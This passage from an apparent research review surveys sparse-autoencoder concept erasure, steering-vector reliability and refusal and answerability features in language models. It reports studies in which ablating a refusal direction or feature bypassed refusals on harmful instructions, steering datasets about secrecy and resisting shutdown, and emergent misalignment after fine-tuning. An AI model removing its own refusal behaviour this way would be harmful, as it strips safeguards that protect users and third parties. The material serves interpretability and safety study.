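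*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) lists the number of male and female nurses and professors in the training set. Women make up 90.8% of the nurses and 45.1% of the professors, and there are about six professors for every nurse. The last column of the table follows from these counts.

| Group | Ambiguous set | Balanced set | As collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | included | 25% | 47.3% |
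| Female nurses | included | 25% | 12.6% |
| Female professors | none | 25% | 38.9% |
| Male nurses | none | 25% | 1.3% |
| Correlation of gender and profession | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |

The correlation between gender and profession is 0.32 in the biographies as collected, compared with 0 in the balanced set and 1 in the ambiguous set. It depends partly on the ratio of professors to nurses, and would be 0.49 if the two groups were the same size and the share of women in each stayed the same. A classifier that called every man a professor and every woman a nurse would correctly label everyone in the ambiguous set, half of the balanced set and 60% of the biographies as collected.

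The published results don't determine how well SHIFT would do on the natural mix. Before retraining, its average accuracy on the balanced set was 88.5% and its worst-group accuracy 76.0%, so the other three groups averaged 92.7%. Suppose those three were equally accurate. If male nurses were the worst group, accuracy on the natural mix would be

$$0.013(76.0)+0.987(92.7)\approx 92\%$$

If female professors were the worst group, it would be

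$$0.389(76.0)+0.611(92.7)\approx 86\%$$

A classifier that always answered "professor" would also be right 86% of the time. Reporting accuracy on each of the four groups would settle the matter without a new experiment, because the biographies in both mixes come from the same source.

Even the natural mix only roughly matches actual use. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept only biographies whose first line matched their search pattern, and they note that the people described differ demographically from the overall workforce. A recruiter's files might also include first-person profiles, which have far fewer gendered pronouns.

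### A benchmark based on SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing SAEs. They rank features with a simpler formula. If $d$ is the feature's direction, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\bar a_+$ and $\bar a_-$ are the feature's average activation values on texts with and without the concept, the feature's importance is

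$$I=(d\cdot w)(\bar a_+-\bar a_-)$$

The first factor measures how much one unit of the feature changes the probe's output, and the second measures how much more active the feature is when the concept is present. A feature that strongly changes the probe's output but is equally active whether or not the concept is present gets a score of zero.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, takes over from the human judge. A faster version skips the judge and ranks features by their importance to a second probe that predicts the unwanted attribute, such as gender. This version needs labels for that attribute, which SHIFT was designed to do without. After ablating the selected features, they compare the biased probe's accuracy before and after with that of a probe trained on the intended concept:

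$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

SHIFT without retraining scores $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)=0.86$ using Marks and colleagues' figures, and ablating only the ten embedding features scores 0.76. An SAE could therefore do well on this measure with features for individual words.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested Amazon reviews, with product category and star rating as the two labels, and report that their findings held across datasets. People express approval in more varied ways than they refer to gender, so deleting a short list of words should work less well on reviews. Running this deletion baseline on the reviews would show whether SAE features have an advantage over it.

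In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) renamed this score spurious correlation removal and made it one of eight measures, which they applied to more than 200 SAEs. They ablated between 5 and 500 features, setting them to zero, and focused on the results for 20. They consider ablation a stricter test than steering. Steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, but ablation removes the concept completely only if it covers all of them. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, scored best, although they did slightly worse on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction.

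The score has several weaknesses as evidence of whether edits carry over. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes it as using two datasets and no retraining, yet retraining produced most of SHIFT's improvement in Gemma-2 2B. The edited activations go only to the probe, not back into the language model, so the score can't measure how the edit would affect the model's writing. The texts used to select features and test the probe also come from the same dataset, so the score doesn't measure transfer to other text.

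### Concepts ablated during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, test a similar idea on a concept that no short list of words can capture. They find directions for unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations while fine-tuning a language model. At the edited layers, the loss no longer depends on how far an activation extends along those directions, so the model has to fit the data without using them there. Like SHIFT, the method needs neither different training data nor examples from the distribution where the problem would appear.

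One of their three tasks concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to general questions. Ablation during fine-tuning cut the number of misaligned answers to about a tenth without reducing performance on the training distribution. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the biographies provide, because the fine-tuning data and the test questions differ in kind, and there is no obvious equivalent of deleting pronouns. However, the edit shaped what the model learned, so the result doesn't show that ablating the same directions in a finished model would work as well.

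An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), reports that the method completely removed a spurious correlation with gender. But it worked in only 10 of 16 scenarios on a second task, where the model had to learn to answer the intended multiple-choice question and ignore another one.

The critics of the biography experiment suggested trying SHIFT on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Researchers could ablate features related to flattery and check whether the reward model still prefers correct answers. Choosing the features would be harder than for gender. Nagilla and colleagues found that their features of high-reward solutions mostly reflected whether a solution was complete. Someone would have to judge whether completeness is a legitimate reason for a high score.

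## Steering vectors tested under changed prompts

Until 2024, most evidence for steering vectors came from average effects on prompts similar to those used to build them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first broad test of whether the vectors carry over to other prompts. They built vectors from 40 datasets, covering behaviours from flattery to resisting shutdown, and then tested them on prompts with added instructions. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer with the added instructions. But for many behaviours, the vectors pushed the model in the wrong direction on a large share of inputs, even with the original prompts.

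### Vectors from multiple-choice answers

Most of the datasets come from a collection that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022, with 1,000 questions per behaviour, all written by a language model. One question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B. Other datasets offer two full statements instead. In every question, only one of the two answers shows the behaviour.

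Tan and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Let $a(x,y)$ be the activation at the answer token when question $x$ ends with answer $y$, and let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the answers with and without the behaviour. The steering vector is the average difference over $N$ questions:

$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

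They steered the model by adding $\lambda v$ to the activation at the last token of a new question. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and the remaining 50% for testing. The main models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both now old. A supplementary comparison added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in all four models.

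### Steerability and inputs that move the wrong way

The behaviour score is the difference between the logits of the two answers:

$$m(x)=\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-)$$

A positive score means the model is more likely to choose the answer that shows the behaviour. Tan and colleagues measured the average score at seven strengths, from $\lambda=-1.5$ to $1.5$, and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line, called the steerability, is the average effect of the edit per unit of strength.

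Each input also has its own slope, which can have the opposite sign from the average slope. The table shows an invented example with four inputs and three steering strengths.

| Input | Score at λ = −1 | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

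The steerability is +0.5, although the scores for inputs 3 and 4 move the wrong way. Steering at $\lambda=1$ doubles the average score, but the number of inputs on which the model gives the desired answer stays at three out of four, because input 2 switches to that answer and input 4 switches away from it.

Tan and colleagues call inputs like 3 and 4 "anti-steerable". For behaviours that were easy to steer, such as willingness to accept a new neutral goal, the slopes varied widely but clustered around a single high value. For harder behaviours, such as a preference for short-term rewards, the slopes often formed two clusters. For many of the hard behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

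Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, later reported results for 36 such datasets in the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They used a slightly different criterion, comparing the score with and without steering instead of fitting a slope.

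Part of this variation comes from the form of the answers. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the desired answer was A or B and, where it applied, "Yes" or "No", but steering still generally worked better when the desired answer was "Yes". In many datasets, one letter was also easier to steer toward, A in some and B in others.

Suppose a vector has an average slope of +1.5 on questions where "Yes" is the desired answer and −0.5 where "No" is. Each slope combines an effect of +0.5 on the behaviour with a push of 1.0 toward the word "Yes". On balanced data the push cancels out, leaving an average of +0.5 that looks like modest control of the behaviour. If the deployed model writes free text, the push toward "Yes" has no obvious counterpart, and its effect is hard to predict.

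Balancing the answers fully prevents this only if the difference between "Yes" and "No" is the same in both halves of the pairs. The difference is added to the sum for $v$ in one half and subtracted in the other, so equal differences cancel. They may not be equal when the answer word interacts with the content of the question. Correcting the model's existing preference for one answer doesn't help, because that shifts the score without changing its slope. The letter and the word explained a large part of the variance in slopes in some datasets, but most of the variance in others remained unexplained, so the vectors may also depend on unidentified cues.

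### Changed system and user prompts

For the transfer test, Tan and colleagues added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the dataset about being watched, for example, the instruction told the model that it believed humans were, or were not, watching it. The instruction either replaced the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a chat model, or came at the start of the user's message. They tested four shifts:

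| Prompt used to build the vector | Prompt used to test it |
|---|---|
| Neutral | User message encourages the behaviour |
| Neutral | User message discourages it |
| System prompt encourages it | User message discourages it |
| System prompt discourages it | User message encourages it |

The rank correlation between steerability under the original prompts and under the new ones was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A behaviour that barely responded to its vector under the original prompts was therefore unlikely to respond under new ones. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect is lost, and would still be 1 if the steerability of every behaviour fell by half. Steerability was lower on average under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen, and a few behaviours changed far more than the rest.

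This test was mild in that the questions, the two lettered options and the layout stayed the same, so a vector that relied on the multiple-choice layout would have lost none of its effect. Tan and colleagues describe it as a test on different prompts instead of different inputs. Nguyen and Tan changed the layout by switching from running text to a list, and Karvonen and Marks changed the content as well by switching from short scenarios to résumés.

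To compare shifts, Tan and colleagues divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector built in the new setting, after rescaling the vectors to the same length:

$$s_{\text{rel}}=\frac{s(v_A,\,B)}{s(v_B,\,B)}$$

Here $A$ is the original setting, $B$ is the new one, and $s(v,B)$ is the steerability of vector $v$ in $B$, measured as a slope. If the transferred vector has a slope of 0.6 and a vector built for $B$ has a slope of 0.8, the transferred vector has 75% of the effect. The comparison excludes cases where steerability was below 0.25 to begin with, because dividing by a tiny slope gives mostly noise.

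The ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. Its rank correlation with the gap between the unsteered scores was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The vectors from the two settings also pointed in more similar directions when the gap was smaller, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen.

This is awkward because people most want to steer a model where it doesn't yet behave as they wish. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop flattering its users, and builds the vector under a neutral prompt, where the model flatters only occasionally. The vector matters most when a user seeks praise and the model flatters nearly every time. It is also most likely to lose its effect there, because the model's unsteered behaviour is so different from its behaviour under the neutral prompt. Building the vector from such conversations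 would narrow the gap, but the developer can't foresee everything users will write.

The correlations are weak enough that a large gap is only a warning sign. Tan and colleagues also raise a more basic reason to expect trouble, in an appendix. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a vector can work on a set of similar prompts even if the model doesn't represent the behaviour as one direction everywhere. To carry over to very different prompts, the same direction has to work across a much larger part of activation space.

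### Predicting which behaviours respond

One possible remedy is to build the vector from better prompts. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They tested all the vectors on plain questions. The vectors from each kind of prompt raised the average score, and no kind was clearly best.

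Vectors built from the same questions with different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions that differ this much can perform about equally well on the same multiple-choice test. A good score therefore doesn't show that a particular vector is the model's representation of the behaviour, and the vectors could have different effects on other kinds of text.

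The consistency of the data mattered more. Datasets whose differences $a(x,y^+)-a(x,y^-)$ pointed in more similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. When the differences point in very different directions, their average may describe hardly any of them. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, develops the same experiments at greater length, so it isn't independent confirmation. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

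Newer models show a similar pattern. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied 38 multiple-choice datasets in six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They measured how well the two sets of activations separate:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared distance between the two averages divided by the sum of the activation variances within the two sets. If the averages are 3 units apart and the variances are 12 and 6, the ratio is $9/18=0.5$. Across models, datasets and layers, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variance in steerability.

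Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known concept direction. In these, the steering vector was closer to the true direction when the ratio was higher (a rank correlation of 0.91). When the ratio is low, a vector may therefore point partly at something else in the selection data, such as a correlated attribute that is missing from other text. This explanation is plausible for real models, but the evidence comes from artificial data. In a related test, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a measure of a concept's "linear accessibility" had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models.

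Bhattarai and Alhanai used half of each dataset to build the vector and the other half to test it, so their ratio predicts success on similar questions. A high ratio doesn't show that a vector will carry over to a new setting, but the ratio can still serve as a quick first screen, because Tan and colleagues found that vectors with little effect in the original setting rarely did well in a new one.

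### Methods that work in some models and fail in others

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because the rank correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. Results for other kinds of vector depend much more on the model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two methods meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) on prompts with ten examples of a task. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt with five examples and used to replace the activation in a prompt with none.

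They applied these methods to 11 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
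| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, wide search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are optimistic, because they come from the best settings for each combination. A user who had to choose the layer and strength in advance would probably do worse.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Tan and colleagues ranked behaviours within each model using one recipe, whereas Da Silva and colleagues tested how often other recipes reach a fixed standard. Da Silva and colleagues also built a new vector for every model and tested it on the same task, so the failures they found show how widely the method works across models, not how well a finished vector carries over to new data. Their third method, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of different layers to make answers more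 factual, without adding a vector. It improved the original Llama 7B but gave most of the newer models little or no benefit.

### From multiple choice to open-ended text

Most people use language models to write text rather than choose between two letters. Tan and colleagues say they are ultimately interested in open-ended text, but they used multiple choice because it gives an objective score and because earlier work had found that results from the two generally agree. However, the vector needs to change only one token in a multiple-choice test, while an early change in open-ended text affects everything the model writes afterwards.

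*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) removed the answer options from its test questions and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. Vectors based on the average difference worked best for most datasets, as they had in multiple choice. But these vectors came from full written answers to open-ended questions, so the result is better evidence that the method works in both formats than that a finished vector can be moved from one to the other.

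In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used multiple-choice questions to choose the layer and strength of steering vectors for seven behaviours in four models, then tested the vectors without further tuning. On new multiple-choice questions, the effects closely matched the earlier ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The same edits carried over unevenly to open-ended tests of sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, so predictable results in one format were poor evidence of how the edits would work in another.

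An edit also tends to change more of what it should leave alone when the model writes open-ended text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs and compared the steered text with the unsteered text, counting only cases where the grammar changed as intended. Similarity was 0.77 when the model was asked to change a given sentence's tense, 0.69 when it was asked to repeat a sentence, and 0.56 when it wrote its own sentence. In that last task, the topic sometimes changed completely.

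### Newer ways of building vectors

Newer methods often build vectors from whole responses instead of answer letters. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the model the same question under two system prompts, one meant to elicit the behaviour and the other its opposite. It then removes the system prompts and compares the activations on the two responses. This brings the selection data closer to ordinary use, although the questions used to build the vector may differ from those users ask.

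Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested a similar method, persona vectors, on 36 writing styles. They built each vector from answers to short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and used five such questions to choose its layer and strength. They then applied the vectors to two models as they wrote summaries and emails.

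Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a distinctive style is less natural in summaries because they are usually impersonal. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that vectors transfer less well when the unsteered model behaves differently in the new setting.

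The size of the loss is uncertain because the judge changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Scoring both sets of text with the same judge would show how much of the drop comes from the vectors.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at standard steering strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed the score, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. The proportion of unresponsive prompts is not directly comparable with the third of inputs that moved in the wrong direction in Braun and colleagues' experiments.

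The same paper raises doubts about what some vectors represent. In four of its five target datasets, a vector built for a different behaviour had the highest directional accuracy. For the preference for short-term rewards, the best vector came from a dataset on accepting changes to one's goals, and it was almost perpendicular to the vector for short-term rewards (a cosine similarity of −0.09). A general push toward certain answers could explain such results but not all of the vectors' effects, since Raj found that vectors for the intended behaviour did substantially better than random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels.

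The evidence so far doesn't show that newer methods transfer better. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review, still rates the generalisation of difference-based vectors as mixed, but relies mainly on Tan and colleagues. To compare the methods directly, researchers would need to build old and new kinds of vector for the same behaviours, fix their strengths, and test both under Tan and colleagues' changed prompts and in open-ended text. Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their findings apply to affine concept editing, which moves each input by a different amount.

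Another approach gives each input its own vector. For models that take both images and text, *Learning to Steer* (2025) adds a desired and an undesired prompt to each input and takes the difference between the resulting activations. Such prompts aren't available for every input in use, so the method trains a predictor to estimate the vector from the input. This could help with inputs that a fixed vector moves the wrong way, but the predictor is also trained on selection data and could give poor vectors for unfamiliar inputs.

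## Refusal and answerability features under a change of data

A steering vector depends on the prompts that produced it. An SAE feature also depends on the text used to train the dictionary, because that text determines which directions a researcher can choose from. In one small chat model, a dictionary trained on web text had no feature that matched refusal closely, while a dictionary trained on chats did. Even with a good dictionary, a researcher can choose a poor feature. A feature that detects a concept on one dataset can do little better than chance on another, or it can still detect the concept but lose much of its influence on the output.

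### Refusal in web text and in chats

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One learned from the Pile, a collection of general text, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and saw 400 million tokens. On the usual measures, each dictionary did somewhat better on its own kind of text:

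| Dictionary trained on | Variance explained, chats | Variance explained, web text | Active features per token, chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% | 57 |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% | 75 |

The gap was much larger for refusal. Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction $r$ by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, using 64 pairs. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and subtracted the averages of the reconstructions. The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels, which leaves

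$$\hat r=\sum_i\big(\bar z_i^{\,\text{harmful}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\,d_i$$

A feature that is equally active on both sets contributes nothing to $\hat r$. The chat dictionary's $\hat r$ was much closer to $r$ than the web dictionary's. It was also far more compact, since it took more than 32 of the web dictionary's top features by coefficient to approximate $r$ better than the chat dictionary's top feature alone.

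The features also differed. In the chat dictionary, the two with the largest positive coefficients fired on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. In the web dictionary, the top feature often fired at the end of the assistant's reply, and the next fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web feature whose direction was closest to refusal fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Setting that feature to zero could therefore change how the model handles a news report about a bombing as well as a request for instructions.

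Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so an SAE of limited size gains little by representing such instructions. The model's chat format can't explain the result, because they wrapped the web text in it too. The advantage of the chat data also didn't depend on the assistant's replies, which the web data lacked. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, with a quarter as many tokens, still reconstructed $r$ better than the web-trained SAE.

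To compare steering, they took the feature closest to $r$ from each dictionary and ablated its direction at every token and layer while the model processed 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the chat feature bypassed refusals more often than ablating the web feature, and slightly more often than ablating $r$ itself. They read some of the answers to check that the model still worked, but did not measure its general ability.

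This test uses the dictionary only as a source of directions, so it doesn't test the encoder. It also doesn't test a direction's sign, because ablation by projection is the same edit for $u$ and $-u$. Adding a multiple of $u$ does depend on the sign, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that absolute cosine similarity misses this difference because it scores a feature and its exact negation as equally good matches. A feature that passes the refusal test could therefore still fail when someone sets it to zero, or change the model's behavior in the wrong direction when someone amplifies it.

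Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base version of the model, before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the version of the model for this purpose. This is a concern for the many public SAEs trained on general text. Krzyzanowski had first noticed the problem in one of them, a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. But the full comparison covers only one very small model, one older SAE design and one training run per dataset. A much wider SAE might learn to represent refusal from web text as well.

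*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search for refusal features in a newer dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B. The search used three methods: encoding the refusal direction, comparing it with each feature's direction, and comparing activation values on refusals and wrong answers. The refusal direction split into features for the wording of refusals, including the opening phrase, the apology, formal official language and hedging. Editing one of these features might remove the apology but leave the refusal. The search found no comparable feature for confabulation, where the model makes up an answer. The candidates included features for the Nobel Prize and for phrases of the form "In [date]". Better selection data can't fix this, because the dictionary has no such feature to select.

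Changing the kind of refusal in the selection data seems to matter less than changing the dictionary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed refusal directions from separate splits of its data in Gemma and Llama models. The directions differed geometrically but acted on largely the same SAE features. Steering with the selected features made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Random features had much weaker effects.

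How researchers count refusals can also distort such comparisons. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a keyword classifier, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot", against an independent judge on 160 answers. The classifier missed refusals that used other wording. At the two highest steering strengths, where the answers collapsed into repetition, the classifier agreed with the judge only 60% and 50% of the time. If a model words its refusals differently on new data, a keyword count could make an edit look more or less effective than it is.

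### Answerability in five datasets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, kept the dictionary fixed and changed the data. They looked for features in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model that indicate whether a question is answerable, and tested them on five datasets that differ in what makes a question unanswerable.

| Dataset | Test examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
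|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | 484 | A one-line passage omits the detail, such as where an arrest took place |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes-or-no question comes with the passage from a similar example |
| Equations | 2,000 | The final expression contains a variable with no value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question asks for the age of a person with a made-up name |

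They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. For each feature, they recorded its value at the last token of 2,000 balanced SQuAD examples and fitted a slope and an intercept to predict answerability. They then tested the best features on the other datasets without refitting. For comparison, they trained ordinary linear probes on the full activations.

On SQuAD itself, the best features at layer 31 were correct about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. The probes have an advantage because they fit a weight to every entry of the activation.

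The ranking was less consistent on other data. At layer 31, several features and the probe did well on equations. A few of the top features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The SQuAD features did poorly on BoolQ. Results at layer 20 were generally worse, especially on celebrities. According to the conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the features' performance outside the original domain ranged from almost random to better than the probes.

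Part of the problem was searching for features only in SQuAD. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features that were more than 80% accurate for every one. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those found in SQuAD.

However, this doesn't show that the dictionary contains one general answerability feature. A feature for famous names could be enough for the celebrity task, and a feature for undefined symbols could be enough for the equations, even if neither detects missing information in a passage. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that specialized features for knowledge about celebrities explain some of the results.

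Features and probes chosen on BoolQ often transferred considerably worse than those chosen on SQuAD, although both datasets pair questions with passages. Heindrich and colleagues point out that all the unanswerable BoolQ questions come from mixing similar examples, so they represent only one type of unanswerability.

### Looking for a predictor of transfer

None of the properties that Heindrich and colleagues examined reliably predicted which features would transfer:

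- **Accuracy on the selection data.** The three best SQuAD features also transferred better than the others at layer 31, but beyond the single best feature this was not a general pattern. The BoolQ results varied too much to tell.
- **Stability under rewording.** Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference to the features or the probe. The same features could still fail on another dataset.
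- **Number of features.** Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on other data the combinations did no better than the best single feature.
- **Similarity to the probes.** The best SQuAD feature had the highest cosine similarity to the probes, but even that was low.

Probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on other datasets varied strongly. Similarity between directions is therefore not a reliable sign that they will work equally well on new data. Small differences that may not matter on the selection data can matter a great deal elsewhere.

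Alternatively, researchers could choose features using several datasets at once. In a hypothetical example, feature A is 82% accurate on SQuAD, 55% on IDK and 51% on BoolQ, while feature B scores 76%, 74% and 72%. A search on SQuAD alone would pick A, but a search for the highest minimum accuracy across the three datasets would pick B. Researchers would still need to test the chosen feature on a dataset not used in the search.

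The study measured detection and made no edits. Its main results also use each feature's value before the SAE sets low values to zero. After that step, many features were inactive and the search found fewer useful ones, although some still transferred well. If a feature separates the two classes only by values below the threshold, its final value is zero on both, so an edit that sets it to zero changes nothing.

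Heindrich and colleagues used simple search methods because they wanted to test common practice, and their conclusions apply to one family of models. They also tried unofficial SAEs for a Llama model but found no feature that detected answerability well enough, even on the selection data.

### Dictionaries trained on a single task

If an SAE trained on chat data helps with refusal, one trained only on a single task's prompts might help even more. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". They trained one set of SAEs on activations from these sentences and another on activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

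They first used labels to find out how well editing could work. If $a$ is the activation of a model component, the reference feature for the recipient $x$ is the average activation on prompts with that recipient minus the overall average:

$$u_x=\mathbb{E}[a\mid \text{recipient}=x]-\mathbb{E}[a]$$

To change the recipient from John to Mary, they subtracted $u_{\text{John}}$ and added $u_{\text{Mary}}$. Suppose activations average $(2,2)$ overall, $(3,2)$ when John is the recipient and $(2,4)$ when Mary is. Then $u_{\text{John}}=(1,0)$ and $u_{\text{Mary}}=(0,2)$, so the edit turns an activation of $(3.2,1.9)$ into $(2.2,3.9)$. They counted an edit as accurate if the model predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation from a sentence about Mary.

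Nobody knows in advance which SAE features correspond to John or Mary, so Makelov and colleagues searched for at most two changes, typically removing one feature and adding another, that brought the activation closest to the one from the changed sentence. They also measured how much of the original activation the edit removed, because an SAE could otherwise score well by replacing the whole activation, even if it couldn't change the recipient alone.

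Dictionaries trained on the task did better than general dictionaries in both tests. When the researchers replaced activations with their reconstructions, the task dictionaries preserved the model's preference for the correct name, but the general dictionaries did not. Among dictionaries of the standard design, those trained on the task were markedly worse at editing than the reference features, and general ones were worse still. The newer gated and top-k SAEs came close to the reference features when trained on the task. The main editing comparison doesn't include general dictionaries of these newer designs, so part of the gap might disappear with better SAEs.

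Many features in the general dictionaries nevertheless had clear interpretations, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.8. A dictionary can therefore contain features that identify an attribute accurately and still be a poor tool for changing it.

The task dictionaries' success is little evidence that they would work on other text, because the training and test sentences shared a template. Makelov and colleagues call their reliance on such templates a major limitation. Munigety used the same model and task to test the effect of changing the sentence, with an SAE trained on 2,000 sentences from one template.

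### Detection without control

Munigety's name features kept firing when he rephrased the sentence, but ablating them had only about half its original effect. The attention heads that solve the task were much more stable. He ran the model on a sentence with different names, inserted one head's output from the original sentence, and measured how much of the original preference returned. For the most important head, the figure was 102% with the original wording and 96% after the rephrasing, so the model apparently still used much the same mechanism.

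A likely reason is that the features captured only part of the information. The 15 most name-selective features explained 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary. Ablating all 15 at once lowered the model's average preference for the correct name from 3.71 to only 3.33 logits, and the model still chose the correct name 98% of the time. If other features also carry the name, a change of wording could make the model rely more on them. Training the SAE on both wordings and repeating the ablations would test this explanation.

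The features that looked most specific did not have the largest effects when ablated. Munigety divided each feature's average value when its name was the answer by its value when the same name was the giver. Across ten features, this ratio correlated at −0.56 with the effect of ablation. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of 322 and an effect of 0.34 logits, while the one for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16, so high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect. The data don't establish that it predicts a small one, because with ten features the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to +0.11. The effect for "Sid" was also 0.85 in another of his tests with the original wording.

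When used as monitors, the same features gave more false alarms on the changed sentences, even though the test was fairly easy. Its negative examples didn't contain the feature's name, whereas a harder test would use sentences in which the name belongs to the giver. Munigety removed the false alarms by requiring a simple sentence parser to agree with the feature, but he had written the parser for the same sentence patterns.

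Munigety also estimated what a monitor would save a company whose model drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. Let $p$ be the share of drafts with an error, $t$ the share of errors that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The expected cost per draft is

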